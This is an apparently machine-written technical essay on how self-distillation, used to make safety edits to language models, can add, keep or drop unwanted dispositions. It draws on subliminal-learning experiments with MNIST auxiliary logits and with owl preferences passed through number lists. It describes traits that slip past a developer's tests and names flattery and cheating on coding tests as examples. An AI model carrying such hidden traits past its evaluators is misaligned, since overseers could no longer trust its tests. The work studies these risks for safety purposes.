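# Self-distillation for safety edits and the unnoticed transfer of unwanted dispositions

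## What distillation copies, and how it is used for safety edits

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers long used it mostly for compression, training a small student to do much of what a large teacher does, because the student costs far less to run. They now also use it to change how language models behave. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons can take a copy of the chatbot, put an instruction to refuse in front of each dangerous request, and train the original on the copy's replies without the instruction. This is called self-distillation because the teacher and student are the same model apart from the instruction.

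The developer in this example wants one change, but the copy has other habits. These may include flattering users or cheating on programming tests, and the same network produces both these habits and the refusals. Whether training on the refusals passes the habits on or leaves them in place depends on what the student copies.

### Next-token probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, write in essentially this form:

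p(v) = exp(z(v)/γ) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)/γ)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and γ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random as it increases. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Someone who reads the finished text sees only the chosen tokens, not the probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of distillation, used the term "dark knowledge" for the information about the model held in the small probabilities of the tokens that were not drawn.

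To train a student towards a teacher, a developer needs a measure of how far apart two such distributions lie. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is not symmetric, so it comes in two directions. With T for the teacher's probabilities and S for the student's:

Forward KL: KL(T‖S) = Σᵥ T(v) log [T(v)/S(v)]

Reverse KL: KL(S‖T) = Σᵥ S(v) log [S(v)/T(v)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the distributions match, but they penalise different mistakes. Suppose a teacher continues "My favourite bird is the" with "robin" at probability 0.90, "heron" at 0.09 and "crow" at 0.01, while a student gives them probabilities of 0.989, 0.001 and 0.010. The forward KL is about 0.32 nats and the reverse KL about 0.09. Forward KL is larger because it weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the student is penalised heavily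 for nearly dropping "heron". Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so a token the student hardly ever produces has little effect. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that training with forward KL spreads the student's probabilities out and training with reverse KL concentrates them, whichever model generated the text. If an unwanted tendency of the teacher shows only in its less likely tokens, the direction of the KL could matter a good deal.

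### Three forms of training

The main forms of distillation differ in which model generates the training text and in how much of the teacher's probability distribution the training uses. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. In the formulas below, xᵢ is the token at position i of a response and cᵢ is everything before it, including the prompt. Each method minimises its loss averaged over many responses.

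**Sampled-text distillation.** The teacher generates responses, and the developer fine-tunes the student on them like on any other text:

Loss = −Σᵢ log S(xᵢ | cᵢ), with x drawn from the teacher

The student gets only the text, as a human reader would. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this target is crude because it gives the token in the text a probability of one and treats every other token as equally wrong, including good alternatives. However, the method needs only the teacher's text, not its logits.

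**Soft-label distillation.** The text again comes from the teacher, but at each position the student has to match the teacher's probabilities, either over the whole vocabulary or over the likeliest tokens:

Loss = Σᵢ KL(T(· | cᵢ) ‖ S(· | cᵢ)), with x drawn from the teacher

**On-policy distillation.** The student generates the response and the teacher only scores it:

Loss = Σᵢ [log S(xᵢ | cᵢ) − log T(xᵢ | cᵢ)], with x drawn from the student

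In this version, the teacher supplies only the log-probability it assigns to each token the student produces. The loss term at each position, averaged over the student's choices, is the reverse KL. Agarwal and colleagues used the student's own text because training on a fixed set of responses never exposes the student to its own mistakes, which it constantly encounters in use.

The name "on-policy distillation" covers more than one method, which can mislead readers comparing experiments. Agarwal and colleagues' loss for it uses the student's text with the forward KL over the full vocabulary. Askin and colleagues also use the student's text, but with the one-number score. The full-vocabulary loss gives the student far more information about the teacher. As Piskorz and colleagues stress, the source of the text and the direction of the KL are separate choices.

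### How fast two teachers can be told apart

A small calculation illustrates the difference between the forms. Teacher A, from the bird example, assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to robin, heron and crow, while teacher B assigns 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. Both output "robin" nine times out of ten and differ only in whether heron or crow is more likely the rest of the time.

With soft labels, one position is enough, because the student receives all three probabilities. Piskorz and colleagues show that the derivative of the forward KL with respect to the student's logit for token v is S(v) − T(v). If the student starts identical to A and the teacher is B, the three derivatives are 0, 0.08 and −0.08. The first update therefore lowers the heron's logit and raises the crow's.

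With sampled text it takes longer. A "robin" is equally likely from either teacher and is no evidence at all. A "heron" is nine times likelier from A, a "crow" nine times likelier from B. If the text really comes from A, the expected evidence per token is

0.09 × ln 9 − 0.01 × ln 9 = 0.08 × 2.197 ≈ 0.18 nats,

which is also the KL divergence between the two teachers. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so an observer needs about 17 tokens before the expected log-odds reach that level. Luck plays a large part in so short a sample: about one time in six, 17 tokens in a row are all "robin" and the observer has learned nothing.

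On-policy scoring falls in between. A student that starts out identical to A produces "robin" nine times in ten, and the teacher's score for it is uninformative. But the first "heron" or "crow" shows whether the teacher differs from A, because the score is the teacher's exact probability for that token, 0.01 or 0.09.

Sampled text can also reveal a leaning. For a single sampled token, the derivative is S(v) − 1 for that token and S(v) for each of the others. Averaged over the teacher's draws, this equals S(v) − T(v), the same as for the soft label. The text therefore carries the same signal with a lot of added noise, which averages out as the amount of text grows. A leaning that left only a hundredth as much evidence per token would still give odds of 20 to 1 after about 1,700 tokens, and fine-tuning sets are often far larger than that. However, this calculation assumes an observer with an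 advantage, who knows both candidate teachers in advance and only has to tell them apart. Only experiments can settle whether gradient descent turns such faint evidence into behaviour.

### Self-distillation and its appeal for safety edits

Self-distillation is distillation in which the teacher and student start from the same weights. The student can learn only if something makes the teacher's outputs different, which can be an instruction or extra material in its prompt, an edit of its outputs, or additional training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher sees a question and an expert's demonstration of the answer, while the student sees only the question. On a task that involves choosing the right software tool, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% with a demonstration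 in its prompt. Training then moves part of that improvement into the student's weights, so that part remains without a demonstration in the prompt.

A safety edit is a training step meant to remove a capability or change a behaviour for safety reasons. Examples include unlearning, which targets a capability or a piece of knowledge, and refusal training. Self-distillation suits such edits for two reasons.

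One advantage of self-distillation is that it needs no outside teacher. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *ThinkSafe* that a model which complies with a harmful request often still has the knowledge to recognise the harm. If so, an instruction can bring out refusals that the developer would otherwise have to take from a larger model.

The other is that self-distillation seems to disturb a model's remaining abilities less. Shenfeld and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations moved the model 1.26 nats from the original, while the teacher with a demonstration in its prompt was only 0.68 nats away. The self-distilled students also kept more of their scores on general benchmarks than the fine-tuned models did. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) likewise reports that, averaged over three base models, training on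 medical material caused almost no forgetting across 14 benchmarks.

This advantage is real but inconsistent. When Zhu and colleagues ran Shenfeld and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average over five general benchmarks stayed at 65.98%, but accuracy on the tool-use task the model was training for fell from 52.57% to 35.05%. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the same method cut an instruction-following score from 40.76% to 17.12%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 33.08%. Piskorz and colleagues doubt that student-written text is what prevents forgetting. In their experiments, which distilled 8-billion-parameter teachers into 1-billion-parameter students, scores on unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points at a low learning rate and dropped by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher, with little difference between student-written and teacher-written text. These runs did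 not use self-distillation, so they do not directly contradict the other results, but they suggest that gentle updates are part of what prevents forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues' method also uses about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Added, retained or left behind

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as a preference for one animal, sycophancy, or a readiness to cheat. When a developer makes a safety edit by self-distillation, one of three things can happen to an unwanted disposition.

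The edit can add a disposition that the original model lacked, if the teacher has it and the student picks it up. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a harmless case of this. Their teachers, with a text or an example in the prompt, tended to open with phrases like "Based on the text...", and the students sometimes did the same although their prompts contained no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. Piskorz and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by instructing a teacher to reason in Spanish. Students switched to Spanish almost completely under every combination of text source and KL direction except student-written text with reverse KL, which largely kept them in English.

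The disposition may instead have been in the old weights already, in which case the student has *retained* it. Self-distillation makes this likely because the derivative S(v) − T(v) is zero wherever teacher and student agree, and two copies of one model agree on nearly everything the instruction does not affect. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, count this as a strength, since training then concentrates on the few tokens that decide between complying and refusing. This is a strength as long as the rest of the model has no dispositions that should be removed.

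A result by Lee and colleagues makes the same point for sampled text. Let p be the model's distribution over whole responses, α the share of responses that a safety filter accepts, and p⁺ the accepted responses with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. For any other target r made up only of accepted responses,

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺).

The last term is zero only if r equals p⁺, so the model's own filtered responses are the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that satisfies the filter. Traits that don't affect whether a reply passes the filter stay in the same proportions. Suppose 30% of a model's replies flatter the user, and a filter for dangerous content rejects flattering and plain replies at the same rate. Then 30% of the replies in the training set also flatter the user. In Lee and colleagues' method, the proportions stay exactly the same only for harmless prompts,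 because on harmful ones the instruction to refuse also shifts the probabilities among accepted replies. A disposition can also change even where teacher and student agree, because updates made for other tokens change weights that the disposition depends on.

Finally, the disposition can be *left behind*, meaning that the original model or the teacher had it and the student does not. This may be accidental, through the same forgetting that developers try to avoid in useful abilities. It can also be deliberate, when a developer distils a model into a freshly initialised network in the hope that only the wanted behaviour transfers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, warn that this might fail if teacher and student share a similar base model.

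To know which of these has happened, a developer has to measure the disposition in the original model, the teacher and the student. A control student, trained the same way by a teacher without the disposition, also helps, because fine-tuning on almost anything shifts behaviour a little. The natural check, comparing the model before and after the edit, can reveal an added disposition but shows no change for a retained one.

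Unwanted dispositions would be a minor worry if they were always as obvious as a reply in Spanish. The concern is with those that pass "silently to the student", a phrase from *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026). Here, "silently" means that neither the training text nor the tests the developer runs for the edit reveal the disposition.

The Spanish teacher fails the first condition, since anyone who opened the training file would see the problem. The condition is met by subliminal learning, which is what Cloud and colleagues called a student's acquisition of a trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. They found it only when the teacher and student had the same or closely matched base models, which is true of self-distillation by definition.

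The second condition is fairly easy to meet, because developers test an edit for its intended effect and for the damage they expect. Fu and colleagues checked their refusal-trained models for harmful answers, for needless refusals of harmless requests, and for losses in mathematics, science and programming. These tests are thorough for a refusal edit, but a model with a strong habit of flattery could pass all of them.

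## A digit classifier that learns from outputs unrelated to digits

Small image classifiers are convenient for studying what a student copies, because researchers can repeat an experiment a hundred times and measure every weight. Most of this work uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. An MNIST classifier has ten outputs, one logit per digit, and random guessing gets about 10% of the images right.

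### Dark knowledge

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a large network on MNIST and distilled it into a smaller one. The large network made 67 errors on the test images. The small network made 146 errors when trained only on the labels, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels.

They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly, or 87%. Most of its mistakes occurred because its bias for 3, a constant added to the logit for 3, was much too low. This is expected when the training images include no 3s. Raising the bias by 3.5 left only 14 errors on 3s, a success rate of 98.6%. Hinton and colleagues chose the correction that worked best on the test set, so the 98.6% figure, unlike the 87%, is a little optimistic. In a more extreme version,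 with only 7s and 8s in the distillation images, the student misclassified 47.3% of the test images, or 13.2% after a similar correction.

The student learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Presumably the first 2 has a curve that resembles part of a 3. Over thousands of 2s, 5s and 8s, the teacher's probability for "3" is higher when an image has strokes like those of a 3. A student that reproduces this pattern has learned most of what it needs to recognise a 3.

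Probabilities this small barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues raised the softmax temperature in both networks during distillation. If we count only the three classes in the example, a temperature of 20 turns the teacher's probabilities for the first 2 into about 0.54 for "2", 0.27 for "3" and 0.19 for "7". At very high temperatures, the method becomes equivalent to shifting each network's logits to average zero and minimising the squared difference between them.

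It's still fairly easy to see how the student learned about 3s here, because the training images were digits and one of the outputs meant "3". Cloud and colleagues removed both clues.

### Outputs with no assigned meaning

Their experiment adds some extra outputs to the classifier, which they call auxiliary logits. These stand for nothing. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random initial weights for a small network with ten digit outputs and a number of auxiliary outputs.
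2. Train one copy, the teacher, on labelled digits. The loss includes only the digit outputs.
3. Take a second copy of the initial weights, the student. Feed images of random noise to both networks and train the student to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs.
4. Test the student on real digits, using its ten digit outputs, which were not part of its loss.

Nobody trains the auxiliary outputs, but they change during the teacher's training because the network computes them from the same hidden layers as the digit outputs.

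Several groups repeated the experiment in 2026. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports 100 runs with three auxiliary outputs, in which students classified an average of 55.28% of the test digits correctly, with a range of 26.31% to 76.04%. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) reports 54.3% accuracy for a wider network with three auxiliary outputs, and about 92.6% with half as many auxiliary outputs as hidden units. More outputs help because each one gives the student another number to match for every image.

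*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the most compact set of controls. The network had 20 auxiliary outputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, and the teacher reached 96.4% accuracy.

| Student | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| No distillation | 8.37% |
| Different initial weights | 9.52% |
| Same initial weights, hidden layer frozen | 8.37% |
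| Same initial weights, all output weights frozen | 73.11% |

Without shared initialisation, the student learned nothing about digits. Freezing the hidden layer also stopped the transfer, while freezing the output weights made almost no difference, so the student must acquire the ability through changes to the hidden layer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) adds that training only the biases, which shift the hidden activations by the same amount for every image, left accuracy close to 10%. In the same paper, the effect also appeared with plain gradient descent, so it does not depend on a particular optimiser.

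In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained teachers on scrambled labels, so that each digit had the name of another. Students trained to match these teachers on noise picked up the scrambled naming. They had therefore acquired what their particular teacher had learned, including its mistakes, and not just features that would come from matching any trained network and are useful for digits in general.

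Training a student to imitate the teacher's untrained starting network can partly substitute for shared initialisation. Cloud and colleagues took students whose initial weights differed from the teacher's and first trained them to match that network's auxiliary outputs. They then distilled the trained teacher into these students, which reached about 37% accuracy with three auxiliary outputs. The method worked even when the student's architecture differed somewhat from the teacher's. Developers often train one model to imitate another, so they could create this condition unintentionally.

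Li and colleagues found that images of random noise transferred more of the ability than real digits did, and that a single constant image performed far worse. Their explanation is that real digits vary in relatively few ways and so exercise only part of the network.

### One gradient step from shared weights

The effect looks less strange after a short calculation. Let θ₀ be the shared initial weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after training. Let f(x) be the outputs that the student will match on input x, and let J be their Jacobian at θ₀, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. If δ is small, the teacher's outputs are approximately

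f(x) + Jδ.

The student starts at θ₀, so its outputs are f(x). With a loss of half the squared difference, the gradient at θ₀ is

Jᵀ[f(x) − (f(x) + Jδ)] = −JᵀJδ.

Gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the student's weights by

Δ = η JᵀJδ,

averaged over the training inputs. The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

δ · Δ = η δᵀJᵀJδ = η ‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training had no first-order effect on the matched outputs for any training input. Otherwise the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction. Nothing in the argument depends on what the inputs or outputs mean. Soft labels put an extra matrix between Jᵀ and J, but it cannot make the product negative either.

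Cloud and colleagues' theorem goes one step further. Suppose the teacher's change was itself a single small gradient step on some loss L, so that δ = −ε∇L(θ₀). The student's step then changes L by approximately

∇L · Δ = −(1/ε) δ · Δ ≤ 0.

The student improves at the teacher's task, or at worst stays the same to first order, even though its training used neither the teacher's data nor the teacher's loss.

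A network with one adjustable weight, w, shows why it matters that the teacher and student share an initialisation. Let the hidden value be wx, the digit output 2wx and the auxiliary output −3wx, with w = 1 at the start. Training on digits raises the teacher's w to 1.1, which changes its auxiliary output from −3x to −3.3x. A student with the same fixed multipliers, 2 and −3, can match this only by raising its own w to 1.1, which also makes its digit output equal the teacher's. If a differently initialised student has an auxiliary output of 3wx instead, matching −3.3x will move its w to −1.1 and give its digit output the wrong sign.

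When a full-sized student network starts with different weights from the teacher's, its first step mostly closes the gap between the two networks' random starting outputs. That gap has nothing to do with what the teacher learned. Having the student imitate the untrained teacher beforehand removes most of the gap, which would explain the 37% result.

Retained dispositions fit the formula too: a habit in θ₀ that the teacher's training left alone contributes nothing to δ.

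### Limits of the one-step argument

The calculation covers one small step by the student, with a teacher close to θ₀. Real training takes many steps, and after the first the student is no longer at θ₀. The approximation also gets worse as the teacher moves further from θ₀. Madl compared the student's actual first update with the one the formula predicts, and the cosine between them (1 for identical directions) fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as the teachers' changes grew.

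Another gap is that moving towards the teacher's weights need not produce the teacher's behaviour. Suppose a model has two weights, the teacher's training adds 1 to each, and the matched output is the first weight plus three times the second. The teacher's output then rises by 4, and gradient descent matches this by adding 0.4 to the student's first weight and 1.2 to its second. The student has moved towards the teacher and now matches its output exactly. But if some other behaviour depends on the first weight minus half the second, training raised this quantity by 0.5 in the teacher, while distillation lowers it by 0.2 in the student. The theorem's guarantee covers only the loss that the teacher's single step reduced, not a disposition that the teacher acquired as a side effect.

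The argument also assumes that the teacher's weights differ from the student's. Many safety edits instead use a teacher with identical weights and an extra instruction in its prompt, or edit the teacher's outputs directly. In these cases δ is zero, and the outputs differ because of the prompt or the edit. The student still learns to reproduce the difference, but the inequality cannot be used to predict which other behaviours will follow. Whether any do has to be tested, as it does for students trained on sampled and filtered text, which Cloud and colleagues acknowledge their theorem does not cover.

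### Weak alignment over many steps

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the one-step account holds over a full training run. At each of roughly 300 updates, they computed the gradient for matching the auxiliary outputs and the gradient for classifying real digits. The two had a positive inner product on 78.1% of updates, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, which is almost perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with one dimension per network weight would typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in magnitude, with either sign equally likely. The student's progress on digits thus comes from a slight alignment between the gradients that persists over training.

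To test whether the lean causes the learning, Kitkana and Arora subtracted the part of each distillation update that pointed towards better digit classification. Accuracy fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. The fall itself is not very surprising, since the procedure removes nearly all first-order improvement on digits by design. I find the second half more informative:

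 the student could match its teacher without the digit-related part of the updates, so that part came along as a by-product.

Li and colleagues suggest why such a weak pull could add up. They split the student's update into a term like the JᵀJδ above, which always favours the teacher's task, and two others, which come from the Jacobian's drift during training and from the teacher's other training examples. They argue that the last two behave like noise and average out, while the first accumulates. They assume this averaging rather than prove it, but their measurements fit it. Over 1,500 steps, students with shared initialisation had a noisy but consistently positive pull towards the digit task, while students with different initialisation had almost none.

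How far the student's update leans toward δ also depends on the training inputs. Before training any student, Madl computed the cosine between the student's first update and δ for 54 kinds of noise. This score had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the students' eventual digit accuracy. Madl had expected noise made up of fine detail to transfer little, but the score predicted an accuracy of 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%. How closely a student matched the auxiliary outputs was almost unrelated to its digit accuracy (a correlation of −0.13), so a developer who watches only the distillation loss would learn little about what else the student is acquiring. However, Madl found the score unreliable as a screen for pretrained language models.

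### Similar representations as a condition

Chauhan and Shah asked whether transfer depends on how much information about digits the auxiliary outputs contain, or on whether the student's hidden layers represent images in the same way as the teacher's. They varied the teacher's learning rate, which controls how far its weights move during training. At a rate of 0.001, the teacher reached 96.2% accuracy and its student 49.9%. At 0.01, the teacher reached 94.8%, but the student fell to 10.4%. The student could no longer use the information in the auxiliary outputs, although the amount was almost unchanged, at 1.79 bits compared with 1.84 at a lower rate where transfer worked.

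Freezing parts of the student supported the same conclusion. Freezing the first layer's weights cut accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the output weights cut it only to 38.2%. But the output weights do need to start out the same in the teacher and student. Giving the student new random output weights cut accuracy from 64.3% to 9.3%, and replacing only those for the auxiliary outputs cut it to 38.0%. The baselines of 42.3% and 64.3% come from the same setup with different sets of five random seeds, so only the large differences here should count for much.

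Chauhan and Shah then varied the distance between the two networks' initial weights in small increments. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two networks' hidden activations are on the same images. CKA and student accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the two are linked in this network, but CKA makes a poor threshold, because about half of the effect remained at a CKA of 0.85 in this experiment, while in the learning-rate experiment it had vanished by 0.89. A simpler explanation for the learning-rate result is that δ had become too large for the one-step approximation to hold. Under either explanation, a brief fine-tune of an existing model is closer to the conditions where transfer works, because it leaves both the weights and the representations much as they were.

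### Attempts to block the transfer

Chauhan and Shah suggest using several teachers with different initial weights. When the student matched the average of two teachers' auxiliary outputs, its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.8%, and with five teachers it fell to 19.8%. They did not test whether such a student would still learn the abilities a developer wants. The approach is also a poor fit for self-distillation, because the teachers would all descend from the student's own weights and there would be no reason to expect their influences to cancel.

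Kitkana and Arora tested liminal training, a method that had reduced unwanted transfer in small language models. The method adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs, applies it at full strength early in training and then fades it out. In the digit experiment, the penalty weakened the alignment between the two gradients during the first pass through the data, and the student learned about digits more slowly. The student largely caught up as the penalty faded, finishing at 48.97%, compared with 55.28% without the method. Subtracting the digit-related part of each update had worked far better, but it required 10,000 labelled digits and knowing which ability to block.

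## A preference passed on through number sequences

The students in the digit experiments matched their teacher's numerical outputs, but Cloud and colleagues' best-known experiment, from 2025, used only sampled text. A language model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the model trained on those lists came to favour owls too.

### The original experiment

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

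1. Give a chat model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask it to continue thousands of short number lists. A typical request supplies 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more numbers of at most three digits. The teacher might reply 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
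4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining requests and replies, without the owl instruction.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal, in many different phrasings.

This is self-distillation with sampled text, and the love of owls is an added disposition. The student also mentions owls in answers to everyday questions, which are well outside the training task.

The effect varies by model and animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nief and colleagues found transfer for several more animals by changing the training settings. They also saw it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

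The number lists can hold enough evidence to identify the teacher's preference, as in the calculation with the two bird-loving teachers, even when gradient descent fails to turn that evidence into behaviour. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a method that approximately recovers the teacher's instruction from the lists, including lists that barely change the Llama students trained on them. An explanation of subliminal learning therefore has to cover both the evidence in the numbers and the student's response to it.

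### Divergence tokens

One early proposal was that particular numbers stand for particular animals. In what Zur and colleagues (2025) called token entanglement, raising a model's probability for "owl" also raises its probability for certain unrelated tokens, which then appear more often in the teacher's lists. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* recounts that when Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) restricted training to tokens without such a link, the preference still transferred.

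In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues' own explanation focuses on the positions where teachers' outputs differ. Suppose that an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher always write their most likely next token. Their lists are then nearly identical and differ only at scattered tokens, which the paper calls divergence tokens. For example, both teachers might continue a list with 654, 823 and 571, after which the owl teacher's most likely number is 298 and the cat teacher's is 301. Only the fourth number distinguishes the teachers, because the first three, like "robin" in the bird example, are equally likely from either.

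When Schrodi and colleagues left the divergence tokens out of the loss, transfer mostly disappeared. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested the role of these tokens separately on a Llama, a Qwen and an OLMo model with 1 to 7 billion parameters. To find the divergence tokens, which made up about 10% of their data, they trained several extra teachers, each with a different favourite animal. They then trained some students only on divergence tokens and others only on a similar share of the remaining tokens. This split produced the largest overall difference in the students' preferences of all the ways they tried to pick out the responsible tokens.

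However, tokens other than divergence tokens can carry the preference. Weckbecker and colleagues also ranked tokens by their estimated influence on the student. For a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top tenth had the same effect as the full dataset but contained only 20% of the divergence tokens.

The signal also depends on context. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites Schrodi and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing the prompts destroys the signal, and Cloud and colleagues, who found that shuffling the numbers within replies does too. A likely reason is that the owl instruction makes 298 more probable only after that exact request and those exact numbers, so 298 is not evidence of the instruction in another context.

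Nief and colleagues found that the student's behaviour can be just as sensitive to context. They trained one student on a wolf-loving teacher's lists under a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. When asked about animals under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. Under Qwen's default system prompt, the figure was 0.9%, below the original model's 8.9%. Other students were trained with the default prompt. Applying their learned weight changes only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt recovered most of the effect.

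A developer who tests the student under a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss the preference. The form of the question also matters. Feng and colleagues found that many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, but brought up the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers.

### A steering vector in the student

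Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the text, but they don't explain why learning to write 298 instead of 301 should change a model's favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* claims that the owl instruction acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to a model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour. According to the paper, fine-tuning builds a similar vector into the student.

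Let h be a model's activations just before it starts its reply. The two vectors are averages over many number prompts x:

v(teacher) = average of [h(original model, owl instruction + x) − h(original model, neutral instruction + x)]

v(student) = average of [h(student, neutral instruction + x) − h(original model, neutral instruction + x)]

The teacher's vector is the change in activations caused by the instruction, and the student's is the change caused by fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the two rose steadily during training. In control students, trained on lists from a teacher with a neutral instruction, it stayed at about 0.1.

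Similar directions could still be a side effect, so the researchers intervened at both ends, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it:

- They left the instruction in the teacher's prompt but removed the teacher's vector from its activations while it wrote the lists. Students trained on these lists acquired almost none of the preference.
- They replaced the instruction with the vector. The lists then passed on the preference, although the teacher had never received an instruction about animals.
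- They added the student's vector to the original model, which began to favour the animal without any fine-tuning.
- They reset the trained student's activations along its vector to the original model's values. This removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

These results occur because a vector that makes a model favour cats also changes its choice of digits, in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes every mention of cats but leaves the changes to the digits. A student with the same weights can reproduce these changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

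Under this account, a student that learns the teacher's vector should favour an animal only if adding the vector to the original model has the same effect. Among 16 animals tested in Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's stated preferences, and none of the four preferences transferred. Across all 16, the vector's effect and the student's preference had a correlation of 0.75. Peacocks looked like an exception because the student did not favour them after two passes through the data, but it did after ten.

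Students also learned random steering vectors, which have no recognisable meaning. These vectors appeared in the students' activations and helped them predict the steered teacher's text, but no trait showed in their behaviour. So a student can become more like its teacher internally without any change that a behavioural test would detect.

The evidence that a vector is involved is strong, because the interventions changed the outcome in both directions. But the vector does not explain everything, since resetting it in the student left part of the preference in place. The results were also less clear when training ran for ten passes. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that students can improve at skills such as counting letters by training on answers to unrelated instructions, and a single vector seems a poor explanation for that.

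It is also unclear whether the student acquires the teacher's liking for an animal or just the concept of that animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual experiments cannot distinguish the two, because they only use teachers that like the animal. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, a student of a cat-loving teacher never names cats as its least favourite animal, which is some evidence that the student acquires the liking.

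In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the prediction about steering in a different way. They trained 102 dog-loving teachers from the small model Pythia-160M, with varying settings. The effect of a teacher's vector was again closely related to transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the strength of the teacher's own preference had a correlation of 0.86, and after accounting for it, the vector's effect did not improve the prediction. Tang and colleagues compared teachers that preferred the same animal, so their result does not refute the steering account, which concerns why some animals transfer and others don't. It does suggest that asking a teacher about its preference is as informative as measuring its vector's effect and takes much less work.

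### Transfer between different models

If the nudges to the digits are specific to one model, a student with different weights should learn little from them. Cloud and colleagues' results mostly fit this, and the one-step argument from the digit experiments gives a reason shared weights help. That argument doesn't rule out transfer without shared weights, since it shows only that they are enough under certain conditions.

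For language models, "shared initialisation" can mean that a student and teacher start fine-tuning from the same finished model, as in self-distillation, or from two finished models whose pretraining began with the same random weights. Tang and colleagues separated these cases with families of small models that differ in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or the pretraining text.

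Tang and colleagues first had to check the model families. PolyPythia, a set of retrained Pythia models, includes some that were supposed to have different initial weights. In the saved files, however, these models had exactly the original model's weights after the first step, so Tang and colleagues trained new ones.

The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentences of the form "My favorite animal is the", completed with one animal. Students trained on 10,000 of the teacher's filtered number lists, while control students trained on lists from the model before it acquired the preference. The researchers then measured the probability that each student gave to the animal's name as the next token in new sentences of the same form. They repeated this for many combinations of training settings and counted how many students scored above the highest control for the same pair of models and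 the same animal.

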